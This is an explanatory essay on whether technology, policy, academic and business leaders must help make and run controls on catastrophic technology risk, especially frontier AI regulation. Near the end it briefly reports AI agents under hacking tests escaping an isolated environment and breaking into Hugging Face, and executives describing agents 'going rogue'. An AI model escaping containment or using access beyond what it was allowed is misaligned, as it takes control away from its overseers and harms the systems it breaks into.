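# Whether leaders in technology, policy, academia and business must take part in managing catastrophic technology risk

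## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Some technologies can cause death or damage on a national or global scale. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, toxic chemicals, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments try to control them with treaties, statutes, licences and bans, and companies and scientists add codes and pledges. Some of these controls hold for decades, while others lapse when a government changes or a new product appears. People disagree about why some controls last longer than others.

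One view is that controls on a potentially catastrophic technology last only if the people who build, study, fund and regulate it take part in them. Leaders in technology, policy, academia and business would then be indispensable, mainly because they know things that outsiders don't and can obstruct rules they dislike. The two main rival views are that governments can bind companies without giving them any say in the rules, and that the public should make decisions about risks of this size, whatever the experts and the companies think.

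Public appeals for leadership often resemble this claim without making it. In the *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other senior public figures, ask politicians to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, and to accept that durable agreements require transparency and accountability. The letter is addressed only to political leaders, so someone could sign it while believing that governments should exclude industry from managing these risks.

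### The terms

Catastrophic technology risk is the risk that a technology causes death or damage on a national or global scale, through an accident, misuse or loss of human control. Legislators need a threshold that is easier to measure, so California's 2025 law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. An AI model must also have contributed to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. This threshold is much lower than the definition above, since an incident with 60 deaths would meet it and few people would call that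 a national catastrophe. Evidence that a rule prevents these smaller disasters doesn't automatically apply to larger ones.

The law's duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

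Domain leaders are people with unusual influence over a technology's development, regulation, research or commercial use. Technology leaders include laboratory heads and chief engineers, and policy leaders include legislators, regulators and diplomats. Academic leaders are researchers whose findings or advice others rely on, and business leaders include executives, investors and large customers. The groups overlap a good deal. Among the signatories of a 2023 statement on the risks of AI, TIME named Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer; James Manyika, a vice president at Google; Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing. Scott belongs to both technology and business, and Sutskever did his research inside a company. Anyone testing the claim who counts such people in more than one group can find several groups represented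 at a meeting of a single firm.

Academics often have influence through an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and advise governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, also requires that members share values and standards for weighing evidence, but they need not be natural scientists.

A lasting control still binds after a change of government, market or technology. Staying in law is not enough, because a rule can survive precisely by ceasing to constrain anyone. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied the popular demand for oversight, while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that his letter shows only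 what one interested observer expected of the commission. But if Olney was right, the Act endured without being a lasting control. A rule can also stop binding because it doesn't cover newer technology. California's legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to assess, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether definitions such as "frontier model" need updating.

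### Five levels of participation

"Taking part" can mean anything from obeying a rule to blocking one. The table divides that range into five levels. It uses a restaurant under food-hygiene rules as an everyday example and shows the duties in AGORA's copy of the Californian law alongside.

| Level | A restaurant | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with rules | The cook keeps the fridge cold enough | A large frontier developer publishes a safety framework and follows it |
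| Supplying information | The owner hands the temperature log to an inspector | A developer reports a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days |
| Advising | Restaurateurs comment on a draft hygiene code, and the council decides | The Department of Technology considers input from industry, academics and others on the law's definitions |
| Drafting rules | The restaurant trade association writes the code, and the council adopts it | Each large developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
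| Sharing the decision or holding a veto | Restaurateurs sit on the board that must approve any change to the code | No counterpart |

The Californian law requires each company to write its own framework and lets the state penalise the company for breaking it. Companies therefore draft some of their own rules under the statute, as well as complying, informing and advising, so the question "did industry take part?" has no single answer.

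*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) graded participation in this way, with eight rungs for citizens in American urban-renewal and anti-poverty programmes, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The most useful dividing line is just above placation, where citizens move from advising officials, who keep the right to decide, to bargaining with them. Arnstein worried that powerless people would get a voice but no power, whereas the usual worry about executives of large companies is that an advisory role will turn into control. She also cautioned that real programmes might have 150 rungs with blurred edges. Advising becomes drafting, for instance, when an understaffed agency copies an industry submission into its regulation, whatever the official procedure was.

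If taking part means only complying with rules, the claim is nearly trivial. A rule about how developers test their models works only if developers follow it, although a government can sometimes do without compliance by seizing the material or closing the plant. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) trace how the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, is put into practice. Regulators set requirements, companies turn them into policies, and the people who build the system must carry them out. At the small AI startup they studied, where one of them works, developers prioritized the requirements that served users or their own work and saw those about verification as box-ticking. Compliance therefore varies in quality, and a state gets more from willing developers than from grudging ones.

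The main dispute is over these leaders' role in drafting rules and making decisions. A company that helps write a rule may make it workable or may bend it in its own favor. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement shift away from the public's interest and toward the regulated industry's. Carpenter and Moss add that the industry must have intended the shift and acted to bring it about, so a rule that merely happens to suit an industry doesn't qualify. Self-regulation, in which an industry or profession writes and enforces its own rules, is the fullest form of participation. The major AI developers had voluntary safety frameworks before California legislated, but according to AGORA's copy of the legislation, the legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

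### Four readings of the claim

Even with the level fixed, "leaders must take part" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave another untouched.

The strictest reading of the claim is that managing catastrophic technology risk requires all four groups. A single lasting control in which, say, academics played no part would refute it.

A more modest reading is that at least one of the four groups is necessary. For government controls, this is true by definition, because policy leaders are one of the groups and every statute or treaty requires a decision by legislators or diplomats. For these controls, the reading is worth testing only if we exclude policy leaders and ask whether a control can last without leaders from technology, business or academia.

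Many people probably mean something weaker still, that participation helps but there are other ways to get what it provides. For example, a regulator that lacks a company's test results can invite the company to take part, compel it to disclose them, or hire its own experts. On this reading, controls should last more often with participation than without it, and a few exceptions would not refute the claim. Someone who believes that governments can bind companies without consulting them could accept this and disagree only about how good the substitutes are.

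The last reading is that participation is necessary but not sufficient. A necessary condition is something the result cannot occur without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life, though oxygen alone is not enough to keep anyone alive. Similarly, a control could fail even though every leader took part, and only a control that lasted without them is evidence against this reading. A defender who answers each failure with "we never said it was sufficient" is correct, but has not yet offered any evidence that participation is necessary.

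A condition can also be necessary but trivial. Oxygen is necessary for arms control, but it was equally present at every negotiation that collapsed. Goertz (2006) proposes a measure of trivialness in *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*. If participation only means complying, it is nearly as trivial a condition as oxygen.

### Why a list of successes is not enough

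A list of controls that lasted and had leaders taking part cannot show that leaders are necessary, however long and accurate it is. To test that, one has to look among the controls that lasted for any that had no leaders involved, since a single case would refute the claim. Controls that failed even though leaders took part would not refute it, but they would help show how much participation helps.

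Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* examines a real dispute of this kind. Theda Skocpol had argued from the revolutions in France, Russia and China that foreign threats contribute to social revolution. Barbara Geddes objected that Skocpol had started from countries that had revolutions, and tested the idea in Latin America, counting as a threat any lost war that brought invasion or loss of territory. She found that one revolution followed such a defeat within 20 years (Bolivia's in 1952), two revolutions did not (Mexico's in 1910 and Nicaragua's in 1979), and seven defeats were not followed by a revolution.

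Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a foreign threat, so foreign threat is not a necessary condition. Geddes stopped there, but Sekhon went on to compare how often revolutions happened with and without a military defeat. Revolution followed one defeat in eight. It happened in about one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat on his most cautious count, and in about one in 34 on a broader one. Foreign threat may well make revolution more likely.

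### An invented example

Round numbers make the same pattern easier to see. Here is an invented set of 40 control regimes; none of them is real.

| | Lasted | Failed | Total | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders took part | 18 | 12 | 30 | 60% |
| Leaders did not take part | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| All regimes | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

Participation is associated with success, since regimes in which leaders took part lasted three times as often as those in which they did not. But it was not strictly necessary, because two regimes lasted without leaders, and one such case is enough to disprove necessity.

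An advocate who reported only that 90% of lasting regimes had leaders taking part (18 of 20) would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because 75% of all the regimes did (30 of 40). If participation made no difference, one would still expect 15 of the 20 lasting regimes to have had it, so the evidence for an effect is the gap between 15 and 18. John Stuart Mill made the same point about English weather, in a passage that Sekhon quotes. Westerly winds blow for about twice as much of the year as easterly ones, so rain falling twice as often with a west wind would not show that rain is connected to wind direction.

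A surplus of three regimes is also small. If someone shuffled the labels "lasted" and "failed" at random among the 40 regimes, a gap at least as wide as 60% against 20%, in either direction, would appear about 6 times in 100.

A defender of strict necessity can reply that the two exceptions aren't genuine, perhaps because executives gave advice in private or because the control had quietly stopped binding. These replies are fair if the defender defined "taking part" and "lasting" before looking at the cases. The level of involvement that counts as taking part also has to stay fixed. If obeying the rule is enough, the bottom row probably empties and the exceptions disappear, which makes the claim true but useless. If only a veto counts, many of the 30 regimes in the top row would move down, most likely including lasting ones, which would be further exceptions.

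Some methodologists prefer to defend a claim that a condition is necessary by calling it "almost necessary". Sekhon sees little benefit in this, because anyone who admits that the data are noisy and the causes complex may as well directly compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the condition.

### What real cases add

Researchers have only a handful of well-documented attempts to control dangerous technologies to study, not 40 comparable regimes, and they often choose among them already knowing how each one ended. Sekhon also notes that methodologists have not agreed on how much harm this kind of selection does when testing whether a condition is necessary.

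Several causes usually operate at once. In revolutions, a weak state may be more likely both to be attacked and to collapse from within, so people may blame the attack for a collapse that the weakness caused. Something similar could happen with technology. Companies may join a ban on a product because they already sell a cheap replacement, and the replacement may then make the ban hold whether or not the companies take part.

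Even a single rule's durability is hard to explain. The economist W. Kip Viscusi studied American workplace limits on cotton dust and attributed their stability to the large firms, which had already paid to comply and were now protected from newcomers by the cost. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support, or the many points at which American institutions can block a change in the law could also explain it. Choosing between these explanations requires judging what would have happened if the large firms had wanted the limits gone, which nobody observed. Testing the claim about leaders against a historical case requires the same kind of judgement, about what would have happened to the control if the leaders had not taken part.

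## The case that leaders must take part

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) states most explicitly that participation is necessary. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the paper's contributors include academics and staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other companies. The paper argues that AI is so open, and applies to so many fields, that "the broad participation of multiple stakeholders" is "a necessary condition" for governing it. It also calls participation "indispensable" for keeping governance legitimate, effective and sustainable.

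The argument for involving every group is that each brings something the others lack. Governments can make and enforce rules, companies have technical expertise, research institutions assess the evidence, international organisations align standards, and the public supplies values and oversight. On this view, rules from only one group would lack legitimacy and deal badly with complex risks. That may be right, but it shows only that one group is not enough. A government with good scientists might manage without the rest. The argument also includes the public, so it supports a broader claim than one about leaders. The duties proposed for companies are modest. They should build safety into their systems, disclose what the systems can do and submit to audits, while governments lead.

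Anyone who argues that leaders must help draft rules or make decisions has to say what goes wrong without them. The four main answers concern knowledge, control, coordination and durability. In the numbered versions below, italics mark the step that the conclusion requires but the other steps don't establish.

### Knowledge

1. A rule reduces a risk only if its authors understand how the risk arises and which safeguards work.
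2. The people who build the technology understand this, and regulators often don't.
3. *Regulators can get that understanding only by letting the builders help draft the rule or decide on it.*
4. So the builders must help draft the rule or decide on it.

In *Debatable*, Chalfant (2026) gathered three opinions for the news site Semafor on whether AI companies should influence the rules that bind them. One came from Vivek Chilukuri, who leads the technology and national security programme at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He said that governments are so far behind that "they often don't know what questions to ask". In his view, companies have distinct knowledge of what new models can do, how well safety tests work and how training methods are changing, and rules that ignore this knowledge would at best fail and could do harm.

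Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, called it "a dangerous fantasy" to regulate so powerful a technology while keeping its builders at a distance. He said the resulting rules would be "obsolete before the ink is even dry". His group is an affiliate of Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), so his side would benefit from taking part. But Chilukuri, who works at a think tank, makes much the same argument, so Leamer's interest isn't enough to dismiss it.

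Chilukuri and Leamer differ on how long the need lasts. Chilukuri wants governments to close the gap in expertise and says only that this will take time. If governments succeed, they will need the companies less, so his claim is about the next few years. Leamer's worry about obsolescence would apply for as long as the technology keeps changing.

There is some evidence that expertise is scarce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for auditing AI systems and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. These scores cover the work of companies and universities as well as governments, so they can't show how much more companies know than regulators. According to the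 report, companies have "the most direct knowledge" of how they develop, test and release models, but outsiders can't easily tell from a company's own statements whether it has put its safeguards in place. Regulators therefore have reason to ask companies for information and to check what they are told.

Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, accepts that regulators know too little and still wants them to have binding power. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. It also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He concluded that detailed safety laws in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers. He preferred laws that made companies disclose their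 safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that legislators could write better-aimed rules later.

By June 2026 he thought that time had come. He proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties for models above a computing-power threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft safety in the United States. Anthropic has published its own legislative proposal along these lines and intends to back it with substantial money. The company is seeking a large part in drafting the rules while asking the government to hold the final decision.

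Amodei's best evidence against fixed rules comes from Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that with a rigid list of requirements, unimportant items can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, but he says the company has seen the pattern several times. The example is a problem for the argument that developers must write the rules, because developers wrote this list and their inside knowledge did not tell them which risks would matter. It helped that they could change the list afterwards.

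The weakest step in the argument is from "their knowledge is needed" to "they must help decide", because companies can provide information without taking part in the decision. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence who also took part in Chalfant's exchange, wants the government to collect as much information from companies as it can but keep them from writing the rules.

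A defender can best repair this argument by claiming that some knowledge can't simply be handed to regulators. Some of it is tacit, meaning that the person who has it can't fully write it down. An engineer may sense that a model's test score is wrong before she can explain why, and a request for documents won't capture that. Other knowledge is out of date by the time a regulator has received it and issued a rule. People also share some knowledge only with those they trust. Staff may describe a near miss candidly to an official they expect to keep it confidential, but say as little as possible to one who may publish it or fine them.

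These points have force, but none requires a veto. An agency can acquire tacit knowledge by hiring engineers who have it, although Chilukuri also complains that the "revolving door" between government and industry has damaged public trust. Officials can keep up with fast-changing knowledge through regular consultation, or through technical standards that they can revise without a new statute. Trust may require confidentiality, but it requires giving companies influence over the rules only if they refuse to be candid without it.

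Chilukuri's remark about questions is harder to counter, since a government can't compel an answer to a question it hasn't thought of. A duty to report any serious incident, like California's, partly fills this gap but misses dangers that haven't yet caused one. How much outsiders can learn in practice is an empirical question. In principle, the argument strongly supports hearing technology leaders as advisers, and gives weaker support for letting them draft technical standards. It gives much less support for involving business leaders, since an investor or a large customer may know little about how a model behaves.

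### How experts change what governments want

The case that academic leaders must take part is different, and Haas provides the theory behind it. He argues that on highly technical problems, officials often don't know their state's interests or how to pursue them, contrary to what many theories of international relations assume. They can list what might happen but can't say how likely each outcome is. Even so, they tend to carry on as before until a crisis or a scientific finding shocks them into looking for help.

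Officials then turn to an epistemic community, whose members can explain what causes the problem and what each policy would probably do. They can show how the problem connects with others, so that a fix in one area doesn't cause trouble in another. They can also help officials see who would gain or lose, and help write the policy.

Haas's most distinctive claim is that this advice can change what a state wants. A government that believes a pollutant from its factories harms only the country next door has little reason to sign a treaty limiting it. If its advisers show that the wind carries half of the pollutant back, signing serves the government's own interest, even though it has become no more powerful or generous. If advisers to other governments accept the same explanation, several states may come to want the same treaty. Experts spread such explanations through conferences, journals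 and joint research, and some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can keep pressing their views.

Officials still make the final choice, but experts influence it by telling them which options won't work. Politicians may also ask experts for advice to justify a decision they have already made, to have someone to blame if it goes wrong, or to put off acting. Haas adds that experts recruited as cover sometimes push the policy further than the politicians intended.

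Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they react to contrary evidence. If facts undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would go on lobbying. In disputes over whaling, he counts whale scientists as an epistemic community and whaling industry managers as an interest group. An AI company would also count as an interest group, although some of its researchers might not. Haas mentions atmospheric scientists who, during the dispute over the ozone layer, stood by their findings against the immediate economic needs of the company they worked for. His theory therefore supports giving researchers in universities and companies a role as advisers, but offers little support for giving executives a role.

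It also does not show that experts are necessary. Haas calls epistemic communities "one possible provider" of advice and acknowledges that domestic and international power limits what they can achieve. When experts split into factions over ambiguous evidence, politics tends to settle the question. In Haas's collection, G. John Ikenberry studied the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, and Haas concludes from that study that experts could agree only on matters that were not politically contested. AI is contested enough that a super PAC is backing candidates because of it.

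Haas recommends measuring an epistemic community's influence by comparing countries and organisations where it was active with others where it wasn't. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. Such studies can show that experts had influence, but they provide little evidence of how governments manage without them.

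### Control

1. A safety rule has no effect until the people who run the technology act on it.
2. Those people can carry the rule out fully, comply only on paper, or move the work to a place that the rule doesn't reach.
3. Governments can't detect or prevent all evasion and relocation.
4. *Developers will cooperate only with rules that they have helped to draft or decide.*
5. So developers must help draft or decide the rules.

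The first two steps are hard to dispute. The World Internet Conference's 2026 assessment bases its recommendations on the similar idea that responsibilities should follow actual control over a model, its permissions and its uses. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can download, modify and redistribute it. The developer then controls only part of what happens, and a rule that depends on the developer's cooperation won't cover the rest. A government also can't invite everyone who might download the model to help write the rule.

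The missing step is much more doubtful. Companies obey many rules they opposed, because the penalties are worse than the cost of complying. Whether penalties would work for a dangerous technology when the whole industry resists is an empirical question. Developers may also comply willingly with requirements they find useful, even if they didn't help draft them, as the example of the AI startup described earlier suggests.

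Those who argue that leaders must take part can still point to work that no inspector can check. The law can make a company run a particular test, and an inspector can confirm that it did. It is much harder to make engineers search thoroughly for dangers that nobody has yet described, or to prove that they held back. If people search more thoroughly when they believe in a rule, and believe in it more when they helped shape it, then participation improves safety. This is plausible, and it supports the view that participation helps but is not strictly necessary.

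The ability to relocate gives companies bargaining power, but it doesn't show that safety requires their consent. A government that fears losing a developer may offer it concessions, but it could also try to make leaving less attractive. Amodei wants democracies to share advanced chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He mainly wants to keep democracies ahead, but if the plan worked, a developer fleeing regulation would also find fewer places with enough chips.

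This argument applies to technology leaders, who decide how thoroughly their staff carry out a rule, and to business leaders, who decide where a company operates. It establishes that they must comply, and often that they must supply the information officials need to enforce the rule, but not that they have a right to share in the decision.

### Coordination

1. A developer or state that holds back alone may lose ground to rivals that don't.
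2. Restraint will therefore last only if the rivals bind themselves together.
3. A few people at the top of companies and governments can commit their organisations and bring rivals to the table.
4. *No outside authority can bind the rivals unless these people agree.*
5. So these people must share in the decision.

An invented example shows where the argument works. Two AI developers, A and B, each have a new model and can either release it immediately or wait three months for safety tests. The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars, after the costs of testing and any accidents.

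| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 0, B earns 7 |
| A releases at once | A earns 7, B earns 0 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If company B waits, company A earns 7 by releasing and 4 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 3 by releasing and nothing by waiting. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both release and earn 3. An executive who promises to wait and hopes that the rival will follow may end up with nothing. If the two chief executives could make a deal that both were sure to keep, both companies would wait and each would earn 4.

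A law would also solve the problem. Suppose a government fines any company $5 billion for releasing without tests. If B waits, A now earns $2 billion by releasing and $4 billion by waiting. If B releases, A loses $2 billion by releasing and breaks even by waiting. Both companies wait, whether or not either chief executive likes the law. So the missing step is false when one government has authority over all the rivals and can enforce its fines.

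The claim that leaders must take part is much more plausible across borders. If only A's government imposes the fine, A waits and earns nothing, while B releases and earns 7. No world legislature can fine B, so A's government has to persuade B's. Heads of government, legislators and diplomats must then agree, and at the highest level of participation, because a state that refuses to join a treaty is usually not bound by it. But for policy leaders, the claim was already true by definition.

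Under Amodei's plan for international coordination, a coalition of democracies would align its safety rules, and membership would be attractive enough to draw in other states over time. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. He wants national rules to be compatible so that companies can comply more easily, but he doesn't propose giving companies seats in the coalition.

The strongest argument that leaders outside government must take part is that rival states won't agree until they see the problem in the same way, and that experts can bring this about. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that a community of American experts played a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control internationally. That community was a collection of factions with some common ground against their opponents, so experts may not need to agree on everything to have influence.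 But playing a key role doesn't mean they were necessary. Expert agreement doesn't always favour cooperation, either. Haas describes negotiations over international commodity arrangements in which the emerging consensus was that the parties would not gain from cooperating, and the attempt collapsed.

The case that business leaders must take part is strongest when companies must act before any law exists. Legislation can take years, as Amodei complains, and in the meantime only the companies can agree to wait, so any stopgap needs them. But a control that depends on their continued agreement is unlikely to survive a change in the market, such as the arrival of a competitor that never signed.

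### Durability

1. A lasting control has to survive changes of government, market and technology.
2. Powerful people who only lose from a control will keep trying to weaken it, and sooner or later they will get an opportunity.
3. Powerful people who have a stake in the control will defend it.
4. *Leaders acquire a stake only by taking part in making the rule.*
5. So leaders must take part in making the rule.

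This argument bears mainly on whether control is "lasting", and it applies to any group strong enough to undo that control. Haas describes one way this could work. Experts who help create an institution often stay on in agencies and advisory bodies, where their ways of working become routine. States may then keep cooperating even after the powers that once compelled them have declined. Haas expects these experts to keep their position until a crisis calls their advice into question. But an advisory body can survive without constraining anyone, just as a statute can.

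The missing step looks false as it stands. If Viscusi was right about the cotton-dust limits, large firms had a stake in them because they had already paid to comply. Those firms could have opposed the limits throughout the drafting and still defended them afterwards. Taking part is one source of support for a rule, and research on lasting reforms may show how important it is.

The argument is stronger if the control needs constant revision. A firm that supports a rule only because it has already paid for it may defend the old version long after the technology has changed. Someone who regularly helps to update the rule has more reason to keep it relevant. Amodei's experience with Anthropic's framework supports this, since he found voluntary requirements much easier to correct than he expects legislation to be. A statute could set the aim and leave the technical details to a body that reviews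 them every year with advice from companies and academics. All four groups could then contribute, three of them without a vote. But companies could use the reviews to keep out competitors or loosen the rules.

Amodei has a separate reason for limiting the state's control over the decision. He fears that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very powerful AI, and he wants checks on both. He would therefore let the government block a model only over the four risks the tests cover, and would add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He comes closer than the other advocates to arguing for dividing the final say. But courts and legislatures can also restrain an agency, and Amodei's proposal doesn't give companies a veto.

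## The case for governing companies without giving them a say in the rules

Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a dangerous model, and his company helps draft the law that would create that power. Some critics of the industry object to the company's role in the drafting. They think governments should question AI companies closely and hold them to binding rules, but should write those rules themselves.

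In the exchange that Chalfant collected, Jeff Hauser says AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". He argues that American companies exist to enrich their shareholders, so nobody should believe them when they claim to act in the public interest. But he also says that no one wants the government to ignore everything companies tell it. Of the five levels of participation, he accepts complying with rules and supplying information, leaves some room for advice, and rejects drafting and shared decisions. If companies can't be trusted to write the rules, though, they can't be relied on to volunteer the facts either, so he needs ways to make them tell the truth.

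Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, argues in the New York Times article *There Are Plenty Of Laws On The Books To Check The AI Giants. Use Them.* that AI companies already have to obey laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory tests for advanced systems, independent supervision, and breaking up the largest companies. Her main evidence against self-regulation is Meta, which began governing itself more visibly around 2018. Almost a decade later, jury trials revealed that it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

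Khan also writes that Amodei has proposed letting AI companies police themselves. That is unfair to Amodei, who asked for binding law in his June essay. Her description much better fits the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee AI development. Michael Hiltzik points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* that the accord doesn't mention government oversight. He thinks the industry welcomes regulation as long as it designs the rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

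Criticising an accord like this is easier than showing that companies should have no part in drafting. Wheeler, unlike Hauser, would let them help draft standards. He writes in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself", and asks whether the powerful or democratic institutions will write the rules. But when AI executives offered the G7 governments a joint framework for setting standards, his *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) recommended accepting it, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

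### Getting information

If companies don't help write the rules, a government needs another way to learn what they know. It can compel them to disclose it, send inspectors, or employ its own experts.

A legislature can compel disclosure by listing what a company must hand over, setting a deadline and penalising anyone who hides or falsifies it. New York now has a disclosure law much like California's (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Investigators with legal powers can go further and demand internal messages or question staff under oath. Khan wants them to establish what AI executives knew about their systems' dangerous behaviour. According to IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure*, she told ABC News that executives had described AI agents as going rogue, while other reports suggested that the companies already knew this could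 happen. A company that did know is unlikely to admit it in a voluntary briefing.

Disclosure takes up company staff time, and a leak could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. A small agency would also receive more documents than it can read. Disclosure still depends on employees, since a company can hand over only what somebody wrote down, and someone has to recognise an odd test result as an incident before reporting it. Staff may write less if they expect every message to reach a regulator.

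Inspectors can choose what to look at. They can ask to see a test repeated, or compare a written procedure with what engineers actually do. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), Khan told NPR that her model is bank supervision, in which officials monitor risk from inside banks before it causes a crash. Keeping inspectors inside a company permanently is expensive, and they need to understand the work. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an adviser to the American nuclear industry's peer-review body warns that an inspection can do more harm than good if the inspectors don't understand the technology. A clean report from a confused inspector may reassure people who ought to be worried. Even a good inspector needs company staff to explain the systems and open the right files, and it is unclear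 how much outsiders can learn without willing help.

It also matters who pays the auditors. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, who might hesitate to upset their clients. California will designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks, which should make it harder to get away with a lenient audit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that the industry fund shared testing tools while institutions with a public-interest record run the evaluations. It also says that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

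Experts employed by the state make both other methods work better, because they know which documents to request and when an answer makes no sense. They can also provide some of the tacit knowledge that a company can't put in a report. But paying them is difficult. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing frontier models, at $15 million. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would employ 30 people and leave nothing for computing, which is also a serious expense. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas fears a "tokenocracy", in which only people who can afford to run the models can do the research needed to hold their makers accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

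Even if a government can afford to hire its own experts, many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and may go back. Hiring state experts therefore makes a government less dependent on a company's current staff, but it still depends partly on former staff.

### Controlling what companies do

Knowing about a danger doesn't stop a company from creating it. Licensing and liability can both control companies without their agreement to the rules, although licensing applies before any harm and liability mostly applies afterwards.

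Without licensing, a regulator who lacks information about a product usually has to let it go ahead. Under a licensing system, a company may not act until an official approves, so it has to wait until it has answered the regulator's questions. Officials still need to know what to ask, but an applicant can't gain by leaving them confused. Drug companies already have to test their products before selling them, and Third Way wants the same for frontier models, which would keep a model that failed its review from being sold.

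Licensing delays products and occasionally blocks a safe and useful one. Large companies can also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, so licensing may protect them from new competitors. It also depends on company staff, because an agency with few testers will rely on the applicant to run most of the tests and report the results honestly.

The timing of the licence matters because catastrophic risks can arise before a model is released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One of the models running the agents had not yet been released. A licence for public release would not have prevented the incident. To cover incidents like this, officials would also need to license some training and internal testing, which is the company work they know least about.

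Liability leaves a company free to act but makes it pay for the harm it causes. This approach especially appeals to anyone worried about industry influence, because AI companies did not help write most of the law. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), law professor Gregory Dickinson defends general liability law because judges can adapt it to new technologies case by case, without anyone having to predict them. He concludes that new technologies rarely need new statutes. Khan shares his confidence in the old laws but disagrees with that conclusion.

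Courts can stop a dangerous industry. Hiltzik recalls that a court order, not a statute, in effect outlawed hydraulic gold mining in the American West in 1884, but by then the jets of water had already devastated parts of the Sacramento Valley. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School told Broadband Breakfast's panel that the United States went three decades without a framework for social media and relied on liability instead, most recently in a $17 billion settlement between Meta and state attorneys general. Khan hopes that injunctions, court orders to stop a practice while a case continues, can produce faster results.

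Liability also deters a company too little when the possible damage exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release is bad for society. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $1 billion, and it still gains by releasing the model. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer would sell enough of it. Holding executives personally liable, which Khan says existing law allows, adds a threat that doesn't depend on the company's assets. Prosecutors would still need documents and testimony from the company's staff to prove what the executives knew.

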